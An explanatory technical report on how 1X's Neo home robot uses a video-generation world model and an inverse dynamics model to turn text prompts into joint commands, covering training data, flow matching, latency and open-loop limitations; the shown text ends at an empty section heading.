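# The 1X World Model: how the Neo home robot turns generated video into action

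## What are Neo and the 1X World Model?

Neo is a two-legged humanoid robot for private homes, built by 1X, a California-based company with Norwegian roots. The 1X World Model, or 1XWM, is software that controls Neo by generating video. Given a request such as "open the sliding door", it generates a clip a few seconds long of Neo opening the door, computes the joint movements that would produce that clip, and sends them to the real robot. 1X announced this system on 12 January 2026. In 2025, the company had used the same name for a model that predicted whether a robot's control software would succeed at a task. To avoid confusion, this report calls the earlier model the 2025 evaluator and the later one the 2026 policy.

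### The company and the robot

Bernt Børnich, now 1X's chief executive, and several partners founded the company in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. According to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles, Halodi spent its first years mostly on hardware, developing its own motors and a cable-driven transmission instead of using the usual high-ratio gears. When Eric Jang joined in 2022, the company had about 40 people in Norway, two in Texas, and Jang, who worked out of a garage in California. In *Leaving 1X*, Jang (2026) writes that by January 2026 it had hundreds of employees, with hardware, design, AI and manufacturing all in the San Francisco Bay Area.

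Neo is 5 feet 6 inches (167 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), roughly half as much as a person of that height. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, a soft polymer lattice wraps the hardware, covers keep fingers out of the joints, and two wide-angle cameras supply stereo vision. Motors move the joints by pulling on cables, which 1X calls tendons. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the post that opened orders in October 2025, lists folding laundry, tidying shelves and fetching things as typical work. 1X planned the first deliveries for 2026. In an outside description, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2026) writes that Neo has a soft body, moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help.

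### The January 2026 announcement

A user speaks or types a request. The software uses the request and the current view from Neo's cameras to generate video of the task, then translates the video into movement. According to the press release *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI* (1X, 2026), the accompanying film shows Neo packing a lunch box, including objects that are new to it. The film also shows Neo opening a sliding door, operating a toilet seat, ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair, and 1X states that Neo's dataset held no earlier examples of these four tasks.

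The boldest claim in the release comes from Daniel Ho, an AI researcher at 1X, who says "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". Taken literally, this is close to trivial, because a video model will generate something for almost any sentence and the robot can then make some movement. If the claim is that the movement will do the job, the technical post 1X published the same day contradicts it. *From Video to Action* (1X, 2026) reports that pouring and drawing remained difficult, and that Neo almost never succeeded when the generated video was bad.

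The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) repeated the same list of chores for trade readers and attributed the claims to 1X. The demonstrations are therefore clips that the company picked, which makes them decent evidence that Neo has done these chores but weak evidence of how often it can do them.

### Ways of controlling a robot

A robot's *policy* is the part of its software that determines what the robot does next. When the robot is clearing a table, for example, the policy takes in the current camera image and outputs the next arm movement.

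Many of today's large robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Engineers build them by taking a model trained on images and text, the kind that can answer questions about a photograph, and adding an output stage for robot actions. Given a view of the kitchen and the words "put the mug in the sink", a VLA outputs commands for the arm directly, without first generating a picture of the future. 1X objects that training on images and text teaches a model more about what things are than about how they move. Such a model may reliably identify a mug of coffee but have learned little about what the coffee does when the mug tilts.

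A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, given an instruction or a sequence of actions. If the starting picture shows a full glass of water at the edge of a table and the action is an arm sweeping towards it, a good world model generates the glass tipping over and the water spreading. That prediction contains no motor commands, so it is not yet a policy.

The 2026 policy gets its commands from a second component, an *inverse dynamics model* (IDM), which works backwards from a result to the action that produced it. For example, if one frame shows Neo's hand on a cupboard handle and a later frame shows the door ajar, the IDM infers the arm movement that leads from the first to the second. 1X uses a video model with 14 billion parameters as the world model, and the video model and the IDM together make up the policy. Policies that predict future scenes as a step toward producing actions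 are also called world-action models.

The policy released in 2026 was only part of Neo's software. In mid-2026, 1X still said that Neo learned and repeated chores using Redwood, a model the company describes as a vision language model.

Much of the training data for robots comes from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely, usually with a virtual-reality headset. To record towel-folding, an operator makes the folding motions and Neo's arms follow. The recording pairs each camera image with the commands the robot was carrying out at that moment, and this pairing is what a policy has to learn. 1X also uses teleoperation to get chores done. In its Expert Mode, company staff remotely guide a customer's Neo through work it cannot do alone.

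*Egocentric video* is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, such as someone washing dishes with a camera strapped to their forehead. It involves no robot and no recorded motor commands, but the picture is close to what Neo's own cameras would capture at the same sink, with two forearms reaching in from the bottom of the frame. In a cooking programme filmed from across the counter, the hands come from the opposite side.

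Whether a task counts as new depends on which training data it is compared with. A task is *in-distribution* if it resembles the examples in that data and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. The robot recordings that 1X used to adapt its video model to Neo consist almost entirely of picking things up and putting them down on tabletops. Relative to those recordings, lifting a cup off a table is in-distribution and ironing a shirt is out-of-distribution. But the video model learned from web video before it had any recordings of Neo, and the web has plenty of footage of people ironing, so the training data as a whole very probably included people ironing shirts. When 1X describes ironing as a task without prior examples, it probably means that there were no examples of Neo ironing.

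Robots also differ in how often they check their surroundings while moving. Under *open-loop control*, a robot carries out a planned movement without looking again, so if someone moves the mug it is reaching for, it misses. Under *closed-loop control*, the robot keeps taking new camera images and corrects its reach as the mug moves. The 2026 policy, as 1X described it in January, generates a clip from a single starting image and then executes the resulting movements. The company had not yet added replanning from new images, which it planned for tasks longer than one clip.

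### Scarce robot data, plentiful video

An hour of robot data takes an hour of robot time, and teleoperation also takes an hour of work by an operator in a headset. 1X estimates that teaching a model tasks that people find simple takes tens of thousands of hours of data. One operator working full time would need about five years to record 10,000 hours. 1X is arguing for an alternative, but the concern is older than 1XWM. Jang recalls that in 2022, when most technologists and investors doubted humanoids, one of their standard questions was how anybody would gather enough data. Recordings are also specific to one robot body, so if a company redesigns its robot's hands, the old recordings contain data for joints that the robot no longer has.

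Video of people doing chores is cheap for a robotics company by comparison, because other people have already filmed it. It shows a huge range of kitchens, in good and bad light, with the clutter that laboratories tend to remove. A model that can continue such footage convincingly must also have learned something about how doors slide and cloth folds. These advantages attracted 1X. Jang counts video models among a few "magical objects" in machine learning that generalise further than one would expect, and says the company bet on them because ordinary video is close to what a robot has to learn. The approach also appeals to 1X commercially, because it expects Neo to improve whenever video models do, and it does not have to do all of that research itself.

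Internet video contains no record of commands. Footage of someone opening a fridge has no joint angles or motor torques for a robot to copy directly. The IDM supplies the missing commands, but training it requires recordings from Neo. Adapting the video model also requires recordings from Neo, because a model trained only on footage of people is poor at generating video of this particular robot. 1X's method therefore reduces the need for robot data a good deal but does not eliminate it.

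### The argument from human shape

Most hands in internet video are human, and 1X argues that this favours a robot with a human build. To open the sliding door, a person in the footage hooks some fingers round the edge and draws the elbow back. A robot with a shoulder, an elbow and fingers in about the same places can follow nearly the same path. A wheeled base with one arm and a two-finger gripper would have to open the door some other way, and the footage contains no examples of that.

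Neo's arm has to follow the planned path, but it also has to cope with touching things. Suppose Neo reaches into a drawer for a spoon and the planned path runs a centimetre too far to the left. A stiff arm would press harder and harder against the side of the drawer until something bent or broke, whereas a human arm would yield a little and slide along the wood. Engineers call this yielding *compliance*, and it is a large part of why Neo has tendons and a soft body.

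Small motors usually need a gearbox with a high ratio to make a joint strong, but a gearbox with ratio N makes the motor's inertia feel N² times as large to anything that pushes on the joint from outside. 1X's post *NEO’s Hands* (2026) gives 100:1 and 200:1 as common ratios in robot hands, and roughly 5:1 to 15:1 for the new Neo hands that the company presented in July. At 100:1 the motor's inertia feels 10,000 times as large, and at 10:1 only 100 times. Gear friction adds to the difference. Because Neo's ratios are low, a push on one of its fingers moves the finger.

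1X believes all this makes Neo's friction, inertia and contact behaviour similar enough to a person's that what the video model has learned about people usually holds for Neo too. The company sums this up as "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do."

The support for this is indirect. Neo managed some two-handed tasks and some interactions with people that its robot recordings did not cover, and 1X reasonably credits the human video. But the result would be the same if human video helped any two-armed robot equally, soft or stiff. A proper test would apply the same training recipe to a robot with a different build, and 1X's post contains no such comparison. The likeness is also limited, since Neo weighs half as much as a person and may not be able to lean into a stuck door the way the people in the footage do.

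### What video leaves out

A camera does not measure force. 1X writes that internet video implicitly encodes where people apply force, which is plausible, since the position of the fingers on a jar lid shows this. But how hard the fingers squeeze is mostly invisible. A hand holding a wine glass looks almost the same whether its grip is just firm enough to hold the glass or nearly firm enough to break it, so a model that learns from the pixels gets little information about how hard to grip. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that now that walking works, the hard part of household robotics is handling glassware without crushing it, and adds that good hands still need reliable autonomy.

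A related problem is depth. The video model learned mostly from single-lens footage, and 1X reports that Neo sometimes reaches short of an object or past it even when the generated video shows the grasp succeeding.

1X itself has largely accepted the objection about touch. The company wrote when it presented the new hands that "vision alone is insufficient for many tasks", especially with objects that are small, transparent, soft or hidden from view. Sensors in the skin of the hands measure pressure, the location of contact and sideways drag, so Neo can detect that a glass is starting to slip and tighten its grip before the glass falls.

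The robot's hardware may make up for some of what the model doesn't learn from video. A compliant hand with a force limit can close on a glass until the resistance reaches a safe level, whatever the generated video shows, which compensates for some of the model's errors. It is hard to say how far this overcomes the limits of learning from video. It seems promising for holding things, but less so for chores that depend mostly on using the right amount of force, such as scrubbing a burnt pan without scratching it.

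For those, the policy would probably need touch as an input. The January version takes in a text prompt and a camera image, but no signal from the fingertips. To learn from touch, it would need recordings of touch, and the internet has almost none. Most would have to come from robots with sensing hands, which takes an hour of robot time for each hour of data. 1X turned to video to avoid this same shortage of robot data.

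## How does a prompt become a movement?

The policy that 1X presented in January takes in one sentence and one picture. Suppose Neo is standing at a table with a tissue box on it, and the user asks it to pull a tissue from the box. 1X used this task in its own tests, with the prompt "pull tissue". Four things then happen:

1. 1X's software sends the prompt and the current frame from Neo's camera to a server.
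2. A video model on the server generates five seconds of video that start from this frame. In the video, Neo's hand reaches over, pinches the tissue and draws it out of the box.
3. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) goes through the video and infers which joint commands would produce the motion in it.
4. Neo carries out the commands.

1X took the split between steps 2 and 3 from earlier research systems, UniPi and DreamGen. In symbols, the server does this:

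v ~ p(v | x₀, c)

a ~ q(a | vₜ, vₜ₊₈)

Here x₀ is the camera frame, c is the text of the prompt, v is the generated video and a is a short sequence of robot actions. The sign ~ means "draw a sample from", so the first line means drawing a video from all those that could plausibly follow this frame and fit this text. In the second line, vₜ is frame t of that video and vₜ₊₈ is a later frame. 1X calls the gap between them W and sets it to 8.

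The prompt appears only in the first line. The IDM works from frames alone, so the user's request can affect the robot only through the video. If someone tells Neo to pull the tissue gently, the word "gently" affects the movement only if it makes the video look different.

### Generating the video

1X describes its video model as a text-conditioned diffusion model. A video is a list of numbers that record how much red, green and blue there is in each pixel of every frame. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to the numbers in a real video and train a neural network to estimate the original. They repeat this for a huge number of videos, with noise ranging from slight graininess to pure static.

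A network that has learned to do this can also start from pure static. It estimates a clean video, the software shifts the numbers a little towards that estimate, and the network estimates again from the slightly less noisy result. After a few dozen rounds, the static has become a video. Since there was no real video under the static, the network fills in whatever its training makes likely.

The text and the first frame narrow down which videos are likely. During training, the network receives a caption with each noisy video and learns to use it because doing so improves its estimates. With the caption "a hand pulls a tissue from a box", a pale blur above the box is more likely to be a tissue than steam. The rest of the video also has to continue from the first frame, so the table and the box stay where they are, and Neo's arms start where they were when the camera took it.

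Most current video models add and remove noise in a compressed version of the video because the full version is too big. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a blog post on world-action models, gives the figures for an open model called Wan 2.1, which merges every 4 frames into one and each block of 8 × 8 pixels into one position. This reduces an 80-frame clip of 832 × 480 pixels from about 32 million positions to about 125,000. 1X has not named the model it started from, so its figures may be different.

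Each clip starts from fresh static, so the same prompt and camera frame can produce a different clip every time. Most of the variation is harmless, such as a slightly different path for the hand, but 1X found that the prompt "pull tissue" occasionally produced a video of Neo picking up the whole box.

A clip can also follow the request and still be useless for control. In a test described in NVIDIA's post, Google's Veo 3.1 received a single picture of a robot arm next to a toaster and a request to push down the lever and then pick up an orange. The generated motion was smooth, and the two tasks came in the right order. But the robot's two-finger gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and almost at once the arm became a different robot with fewer joints, so no sequence of commands to the real arm could reproduce the video.

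1X wants any clip used for control to meet three requirements. The viewpoint and distances must match what Neo's camera would record. Neo's body must move only in ways its joints and motors allow. Objects must behave physically, so a tissue must not jump into the hand from two centimetres away. 1X admits that even after it adapted its model to Neo, the clips still tend to show success too often.

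### Reading commands out of the frames

The IDM takes two frames at a time. If Neo's fingers are open above the tissue in frame 40 and closed on it in frame 48, the IDM outputs the sequence of joint commands that leads from the first picture to the second. It then moves forward one frame and does the same for frames 41 and 49, and so on to the end of the clip. 1X gives no frame rate, but at 20 frames a second, eight frames would cover 0.4 seconds.

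The IDM has an easier problem to solve than a VLA. Given only the picture of the box and the words "pull tissue", a VLA has to work out which hand to use, which side to approach from and where to pinch. The frames the IDM receives already show all three. NVIDIA lists this advantage among the hypotheses behind world-action models, and adds that nobody has yet run clean matched comparisons.

1X based its two-frame IDM on the one that Joel Jang (not 1X's Eric Jang), Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA for *DreamGen* (2025). They gave it neither the instruction nor the robot's joint readings, so that it would learn only how the robot moves. An IDM given the instruction might output a typical tissue-pulling motion whatever the frames showed, even if Neo reached 5 cm further to the left than usual in the video.

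An IDM doesn't need good demonstrations either. 1X trained its own on unfiltered recordings of Neo, including some of random movements. *EVO-WAM* (2026), which describes another robot system with an IDM, explains that a failed attempt still pairs a motion with the commands that caused it. If Neo misses the tissue, the recording still shows which commands move the arm along that path. Random movement may even be more useful than tidy demonstrations, because it takes the arm to places where an operator doing chores would rarely put it.

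*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published match to 1X's IDM, as part of a system that turns videos of people into training data for robots. Its IDM also combines a Depth Anything backbone with a flow-matching head, and the paper gives many details that 1X leaves out. The IDM takes frames one second apart and outputs 20 steps of commands for every joint at once. For one of the paper's two-armed robots, each step contains 66 numbers.

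These numbers are commands, which differ slightly from the positions the robot reaches. On Lee and colleagues' robots, the recorded position trails the command by four steps, or a fifth of a second. The difference is greatest when the hand touches something. To hold a tissue, the controller may have to command the fingers to close further than they can, which makes them press on it. The frame shows only where the fingers stopped, so an IDM can learn at most how far operators usually commanded the hand to close past the point of contact.

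### What flow matching does

Two frames do not always determine the commands. If Neo's elbow is outside the camera's view, for example, several combinations of shoulder and elbow angles may put the hand in the same place. A simple network that outputs one best guess tends towards the average of the possibilities, and the average of two good arm positions may be a bad one. A generative model avoids this by sampling one complete possibility at a time.

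The IDM's output stage is a generative model of this sort. It uses *flow matching*, a method from *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). Like diffusion, flow matching turns random noise into data in small steps, and *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) notes that the two methods are equivalent under some technical conditions. Here the data are joint commands instead of pixels.

To train the network, engineers take a recorded sequence of actions a, draw some random noise ε of the same size, and pick a number s between 0 and 1. They blend the noise and the actions:

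xₛ = (1 − s) ε + s a

At s = 0 the blend is all noise, and at s = 1 it is the recorded action. As s grows, the blend moves in a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along the line is always a − ε. The network receives the blend, the value of s and the features of the two frames, and has to predict this velocity. The training loss is the squared error:

‖ h(xₛ, s | vₜ, vₜ₊₈) − (a − ε) ‖²

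If the recorded command for one joint is 0.30 radians and the noise is −0.50, the blend halfway along, at s = 0.5, is −0.10. The network should predict a velocity of 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. To use the trained network, the software starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity. In four steps of 0.25 each, it goes from −0.50 to −0.30, −0.10, 0.10 and then 0.30, the recorded command.

In practice the path bends, because a given blend could have come from many different recorded actions. The network learns an average velocity over all of them and has to correct the direction as the noise clears. Still, as *StocBench* (2026) explains, training on straight lines makes the paths straighter than those of ordinary diffusion, so the software can take fewer steps. 1X does not say how many steps its IDM needs.

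### Why the backbone is a depth model

Before the flow-matching head can use the frames, a *backbone* network must turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Jang and colleagues used a vision encoder called SigLIP-2 for this. 1X replaced it with Depth Anything, a model that uses a single ordinary image to estimate how far away each part of the scene is.

A rough calculation suggests why this could help. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, the size that Lee and colleagues feed to their IDM, and covers a 90-degree field of view. A hand 8 cm wide and 50 cm straight ahead is then about 18 pixels across. If Neo reaches 3 cm further, the hand shrinks to about 17 pixels. The shoulder and elbow need clearly different commands for these two positions, even though the hand's width differs by only about one pixel. A network trained to recognise objects can ignore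 that difference, because it should identify a hand in both cases, but a network trained to estimate depth has to pick up on such cues, including shading, perspective and which object hides which.

The IDM probably never produces a depth map. Lee and colleagues remove the output stage of Depth Anything that would produce one and keep only the internal features. They also retrain the later layers on their robot recordings. 1X likewise writes that it passes embeddings from the backbone to the flow-matching head.

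1X published no comparison between Depth Anything and another backbone, so the benefit is plausible but has not been tested publicly. A depth backbone also cannot correct a clip that gets the depth wrong, so even an accurate IDM will send Neo's hand to the wrong place. Neo could in principle measure distance by comparing the images from its two cameras, as Lee and colleagues' IDM can, but in January 1X still listed depth or stereo input as future work.

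### Averaging over noise and windows

Because the windows overlap, the IDM makes several predictions for the same moment. For example, the commands between frames 47 and 48 fall inside eight windows, from frames 40 to 48 through frames 47 to 55. Each window can also produce several predictions, one for each noise value that the flow-matching head starts from. 1X averages all the predictions for each point in time.

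The company says it averages the estimates to keep the motion smooth. Two neighbouring windows might give wrist angles of 0.31 and 0.28 radians for the same instant, and the arm would jerk if the software switched from one to the other. Averaging also cancels some of the random error. Four noise values and eight windows would give 32 estimates, and if their errors were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The real gain must be smaller, because neighbouring windows contain nearly the same pictures and their estimates have many of the same errors.

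Averaging the samples can undo the benefit of using a generative head. If half of the samples have Neo's elbow tucked in and half have it sticking out, their average is the bad compromise that flow matching was supposed to avoid. Averaging is safe only if the two frames nearly determine the commands, so that the samples differ only by small errors. This is usually a reasonable assumption for frames a fraction of a second apart, but less so when part of the arm is out of view.

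Averaging also blurs quick movements, such as fingers snapping shut on a tissue. Other groups have tried to limit this. Lee and colleagues smooth the averaged commands again, over nine frames for the arms but only five for the hands. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes an IDM that works on clips of 17 frames and gives more weight to estimates near the middle of each clip, which have about as much context before them as after.

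1X gives no error figures for its IDM, but tests of related models offer some evidence of how accurate the commands are. Lee and colleagues replayed inferred actions in simulated copies of the original scenes, without correcting them along the way, and the robot completed the task in 69.7% of 66 episodes. When they instead computed the actions from the pose of the human hand in the source video, the robot's success rate was 34.8%. These results are encouraging for a system that executes its commands without visual feedback.

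But their IDM estimated the position of the wrist less accurately than a separate program that tracks human hands, so they corrected the wrist with that program's output. Without the correction, the success rate of policies trained on the inferred actions dropped from 75.9% to 65.2% on familiar tasks and from 73.0% to 48.0% on new ones. The researchers attribute the larger drop partly to motions missing from the IDM's training data. 1X generates video of Neo directly, so there is no human hand to track, and its IDM has to infer the wrist's position without this correction. 1X's recordings of random movement should make unfamiliar motions rarer.

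Jang and colleagues also examined which of the two stages causes most failures. They replayed the inferred actions in a simulated copy of the robot and compared the result with the generated video. Usually the IDM had followed the video well enough, and the error was in the video itself. This fits 1X's report that Neo almost never succeeds after a bad clip.

### Throwing out impossible clips

1X says it uses "the IDM's metrics and rejection sampling to enforce kinematic correctness of generations". *Rejection sampling* means generating a candidate, testing it, and discarding it if it fails. If a clip shows Neo's forearm growing by 10 cm to reach the tissue box, the server can discard the clip and generate another from fresh noise.

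1X does not say which metrics it means. One possible test is whether the inferred commands exceed Neo's joint limits or top speeds. Another is whether the IDM's samples agree with each other. They would probably disagree if the video showed an arm bending in an impossible way, because nothing in the training recordings matches that. The only IDM-based measure that 1X describes compares the inferred actions with the actions in a real recording of the same task. That works for choosing between versions of the video model, but not for a live request, which has no recording yet.

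Whatever the metric, this kind of check misses movements that are feasible but don't match the prompt. Neo can pick up the whole tissue box, so that clip would pass. Catching the mistake requires comparing the clip with the prompt. 1X has separately tried generating several clips and picking the best.

Each rejected clip also adds another wait. If the server discarded one clip in three, it would generate 1.5 clips on average for each one it used. It is unclear how often the server rejects clips in practice, or whether it does so at all for ordinary requests. 1X's main tests of the January policy used a single generation per attempt, and the company says it ran its real-world comparisons of training recipes without filtering.

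### Seventeen seconds for a tissue

In January, the video model took 11 seconds to generate 5 seconds of video, even though 1X had spread the work over several GPUs. The IDM took one more second. Neo therefore stands still for 12 seconds after the request, then moves for 5. If all goes well, the tissue is out of the box after 17 seconds.

Longer chores need several clips. A chore with one minute of movement takes twelve, and if the server starts each clip only when Neo has finished the one before, the total is

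12 × (12 + 5) = 204 seconds,

or nearly three and a half minutes. Neo would spend 144 of those seconds waiting. The calculation assumes that no clip fails and that network delays are negligible. It also goes beyond anything 1X has demonstrated, since the January policy handled single clips.

The server could save time by working on the next clip while Neo carries out the current one, so the minute of movement would take about 149 seconds. But the server would have to start the next clip from the last generated frame, because the real one does not exist yet, and any difference between the video and reality would carry over into the next clip. For Neo to move without pauses, the two models together would have to finish a 5-second clip in 5 seconds, 2.4 times as fast as in January.

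Other policies are much quicker than the 1X World Model, which takes 12 seconds. NVIDIA quotes 590 to 800 milliseconds per batch of actions for world-action models that generate video, and about 190 milliseconds for Pi-0.5, a well-known VLA. Those figures come from different models and hardware, and a batch may cover less than five seconds of movement, but the gap is still large.

Much of the time goes into repeated rounds of noise removal, and developers of video models have learned to use far fewer of them. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running AI models efficiently, reports generating a 10.1-second clip in about 8.7 seconds on eight GPUs, using MiniMax H3, a model unconnected with 1X. A large part of the speedup came from cutting the number of passes through the network from 49 to four.

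Using fewer steps can reduce video quality. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, describes cutting another video model from 40–80 steps to four, which reduced generation time from more than two minutes to about six seconds. It warns that the faster version produces more visual errors and is worse at consistency and physics in scenes with a lot of action. Someone watching for entertainment may not mind if a finger briefly passes through the tissue, but Neo would execute the motion, so for 1X the loss of physical accuracy could easily outweigh the shorter wait.

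1X has not published a newer speed figure. When 1X (2026) announced its World Model Lab in June, it said it would train its own video models from scratch instead of only adapting existing ones. That would give the company more control over the trade-off between speed and quality.

### When the tissue slips

Suppose the clip is good and the commands are accurate. Two seconds into the movement, Neo's fingers close on the tissue, but the paper is smoother than usual and slips out. The remaining three seconds of commands were inferred from a video in which the tissue was in the hand, so the arm lifts, draws back and finishes the movement empty-handed. The camera is still running, but the policy doesn't use its pictures until the movement is over.

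This is open-loop control. The motors presumably still correct small deviations from the commanded positions, and Neo's soft joints absorb some bumps, but neither helps the robot find a lost tissue. Better video would not solve the problem either. Whether the tissue slips depends on friction and on exactly where the fingertips land. One photograph of the box contains very little information about either, so even an excellent video model can only generate one of the things that might happen.

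Errors also compound over a longer chore. If each 5-second clip had a 90% chance of success and no failure could be repaired, a chore of twelve clips would succeed about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), or about 7% of the time if each clip's chance were 80%.

To fix this, 1X proposes "closed-loop replanning with memory context". Replanning means carrying out only part of a clip, taking a new picture, and generating a new clip from there. *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such a loop for robots that drive around. The robot executes a few of the actions its IDM inferred, collects new images, and runs the video model again. In the tissue example, the next picture would show the tissue still in the box, and the next clip could begin with the hand going back for it.

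Frequent replanning is hardly practical at January's speed. If Neo carried out one second of each clip and then spent 12 seconds replanning, a minute of movement would take 60 × (12 + 1) = 780 seconds, or 13 minutes. Shorter clips would reduce the delay, but Neo would need a new plan within a fraction of a second to catch a slipping object. 1X says that reactive tasks and those with a lot of contact need faster inference.

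Memory is necessary because a single picture leaves out too much. It does not show whether the arm is at rest or already moving, so a clip that starts in mid-reach could begin with a jolt. It also does not show what has gone out of view. If Neo's own hand covers the opening of the box, the current frame cannot settle whether a tissue is still sticking out, although a frame from two seconds earlier could. In a longer chore the robot may have to know which of two identical plates it has already washed. The first formula would have to change from p(v | x₀, c) to something like

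p(v | x₋ₙ, …, x₋₁, x₀, c)

where the additional terms are earlier camera frames. NVIDIA's post describes a model of this type, LingBot-VA, whose developers trained it on long visual histories so that it could keep replanning as the robot moves. Longer histories mean more data for the network to process at each step, which adds to the time that 1X is trying to reduce.

To recover from a failed grasp, the video model would also need to generate a sensible continuation from a new picture, such as one of a crumpled tissue half out of the box. 1X selected its pick-and-place recordings for quality, so they probably contain few fumbled grasps. People often fumble in ordinary video, so the model may have learned something about second attempts from it, but 1X has not yet published a test of whether Neo can make one.

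## What was the model trained on, and which ingredients mattered?

1X trained the two parts of the 2026 policy separately. The video model began as an existing model trained on web video, which 1X trained further on footage of people and then on recordings of Neo. 1X trained the IDM only on recordings of Neo.

| Part | Training data | Amount | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | Web video | "Web-scale", with no figure | How scenes in general look and change |
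| Video model | Egocentric video of people | 900 hours | How hands do chores, seen from the worker's viewpoint |
| Video model | Selected recordings of Neo | 70 hours | What Neo looks like and how it moves |
| IDM | Unfiltered recordings of Neo | 400 hours | Which commands produce which motion |

Suppose the video model has to continue a picture of Neo standing at a sink. After web training alone, it can probably generate convincing plates and running water, but it may drift to a viewpoint across the kitchen or give Neo human hands. The egocentric footage teaches it the view from the worker's head. 1X reports that after this stage the model had learned manipulation in general but still struggled to generate Neo doing it. The last 70 hours of data taught it what Neo looks like and how its joints move.

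Jang and colleagues measured how much this last step matters for another humanoid, the Fourier GR1. They gave several video models a picture of the robot and an instruction for a task its recordings did not cover, then had GPT-4o judge whether the generated clip showed the robot doing the task. Wan 2.1 scored 0% before training on recordings of the robot and 72.3% after. The unadapted models apparently often showed human hands in place of robot arms, since that is the first item on the checklist for judging them.

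Extra training can also make a model worse at things it could already do. After 70 hours of tabletop data, for example, it might get worse at tasks involving doors. Jang and colleagues limited this loss with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. 1X has not said how it dealt with the problem.

### Seventy hours of picking and placing

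1X divided its 70 hours into segments and counted them by type. Neo picks something up in 69.4% of the segments and puts something down in 29.3%, and the remaining 1.3% are something else. (The chart's caption gives 98.5% for picking and placing together, although the two figures add up to 98.7%.) If the segments are about equally long, everything other than picking and placing comes to less than an hour. 1X also kept only tabletop work in which Neo's hands are in view.

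This data is narrow for a robot that is supposed to iron shirts, but some of it applies to ironing. Neo has to grasp an iron by its handle much as it grasps a mug, and its elbow bends the same way for both. The model has to learn the long strokes across the fabric from video of people.

The IDM can also learn from failed and random movements, so 1X left its 400 hours of training data unfiltered. The video model needs cleaner recordings because it learns to generate videos like those it was trained on. Recordings full of dropped mugs would lead to clips of Neo dropping mugs.

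Jang and colleagues generally used the same recordings for both models. For the GR1, these were 2,884 pick-and-place demonstrations from a single lab, but the resulting IDM also had to label videos of hammering and folding. 1X's separate and more varied collection seems safer, because scrubbing a plate involves small circular motions that are rare in pick-and-place recordings.

### How much robot data did 1X avoid?

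1X says that its model generalises "without pre-training on large-scale robot data or any related teleoperated demonstrations". This means that training did not begin with a huge collection of robot recordings, and that the model did not learn from demonstrations in which an operator guides Neo through the new task, such as ironing. It does not mean that the system needs hardly any robot data.

It does not rule out the 70 hours for the video model or the 400 hours for the IDM. The total is between 400 and 470 hours, depending on whether the smaller set is part of the larger one. An operator working full time would need 10 to 12 weeks to record that much. Some of it must be teleoperation or something similar, since high-quality pick-and-place recordings require deliberate control of Neo. Jang and colleagues say that generalising to new behaviours without any robot data is an open research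 question.

The first half of the claim is less impressive than it sounds, because other models have also been trained without large-scale robot data. 1X contrasts its method with VLAs that need tens of thousands of hours, and it lists Helix, from the rival humanoid maker Figure, among today's VLAs. But Figure's *Helix* post reports that the model learned from about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings. *Ψ0* (Wei, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid VLA with a recipe even closer to 1X's, trained on 829 hours of egocentric video and 31 hours of robot data. So a policy can learn from a few hundred hours of robot data or less without generating video.

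Wei and colleagues also recorded 80 teleoperated demonstrations of every task they tested. Most of their tasks take over a minute, so that is usually at least an hour and a half of recordings per task. 1X recorded none for ironing or for opening a sliding door. The word "related" is broad, since picking up a mug is related to picking up a watering can, but nothing in the tabletop data looks much like a sliding door.

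The training recipe 1X published in June 2026 includes recordings of remotely operated robots alongside web video, egocentric video and simulation, so the company does not seem to want to phase out robot data.

### Longer captions

Each training clip comes with a caption, and in many egocentric datasets the caption is only a few words long. 1X therefore had a vision-language model write more detailed ones, a process it calls *caption upsampling*. This invented example illustrates the difference:

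- **Before:** "Wash plate."
- **After:** "The left hand holds a white plate by its rim over a steel sink. The right hand picks up a yellow sponge and rubs it in small circles from the middle of the plate to the edge. The plate stays in the left hand."

Many different videos fit the short caption. The person might use a brush, hold the plate in the other hand, or just run it under the tap. Because the caption barely helps the network predict which of these happens, the network learns to give it little weight. Each phrase of the long caption describes something visible, so using the text improves the network's predictions. 1X adds that its base model was trained on detailed captions, so short ones differ from its training data.

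*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes poor instruction following as a significant limitation of video models that take text prompts. 1X took its remedy, detailed captions, from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues trained identical image models on the same pictures with different captions. For example, one picture of a bathtub came from the web with a scrap of text about a plumbing retailer, while their captioning model described the tub, the wooden wall behind it, three hanging lamps and a potted plant. Models trained on such descriptions scored higher on an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt.

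Betker and colleagues also found that a model trained on long captions works best with long prompts, but people don't talk that way. Someone who wants a tissue will say "pull tissue" without specifying the thumb and index finger. To address this, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand the user's prompt before the image model received it.

The same trick works for robot video. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, gives a vision-language model the starting picture and a short instruction, such as to pick up a stapler and stay still. The model then describes the hand lowering slowly and grasping the stapler between thumb and index finger. *World Model Self-Distillation* (2026) instead trains a video model to do from a short instruction what it can already do from a detailed caption.

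1X describes upsampling only as part of training, so it is unclear whether its software also expands a customer's request. If it does, the expansion matters a good deal, because adding a phrase like "with the left hand" specifies part of the movement before the video model generates any frames.

### Choosing a checkpoint

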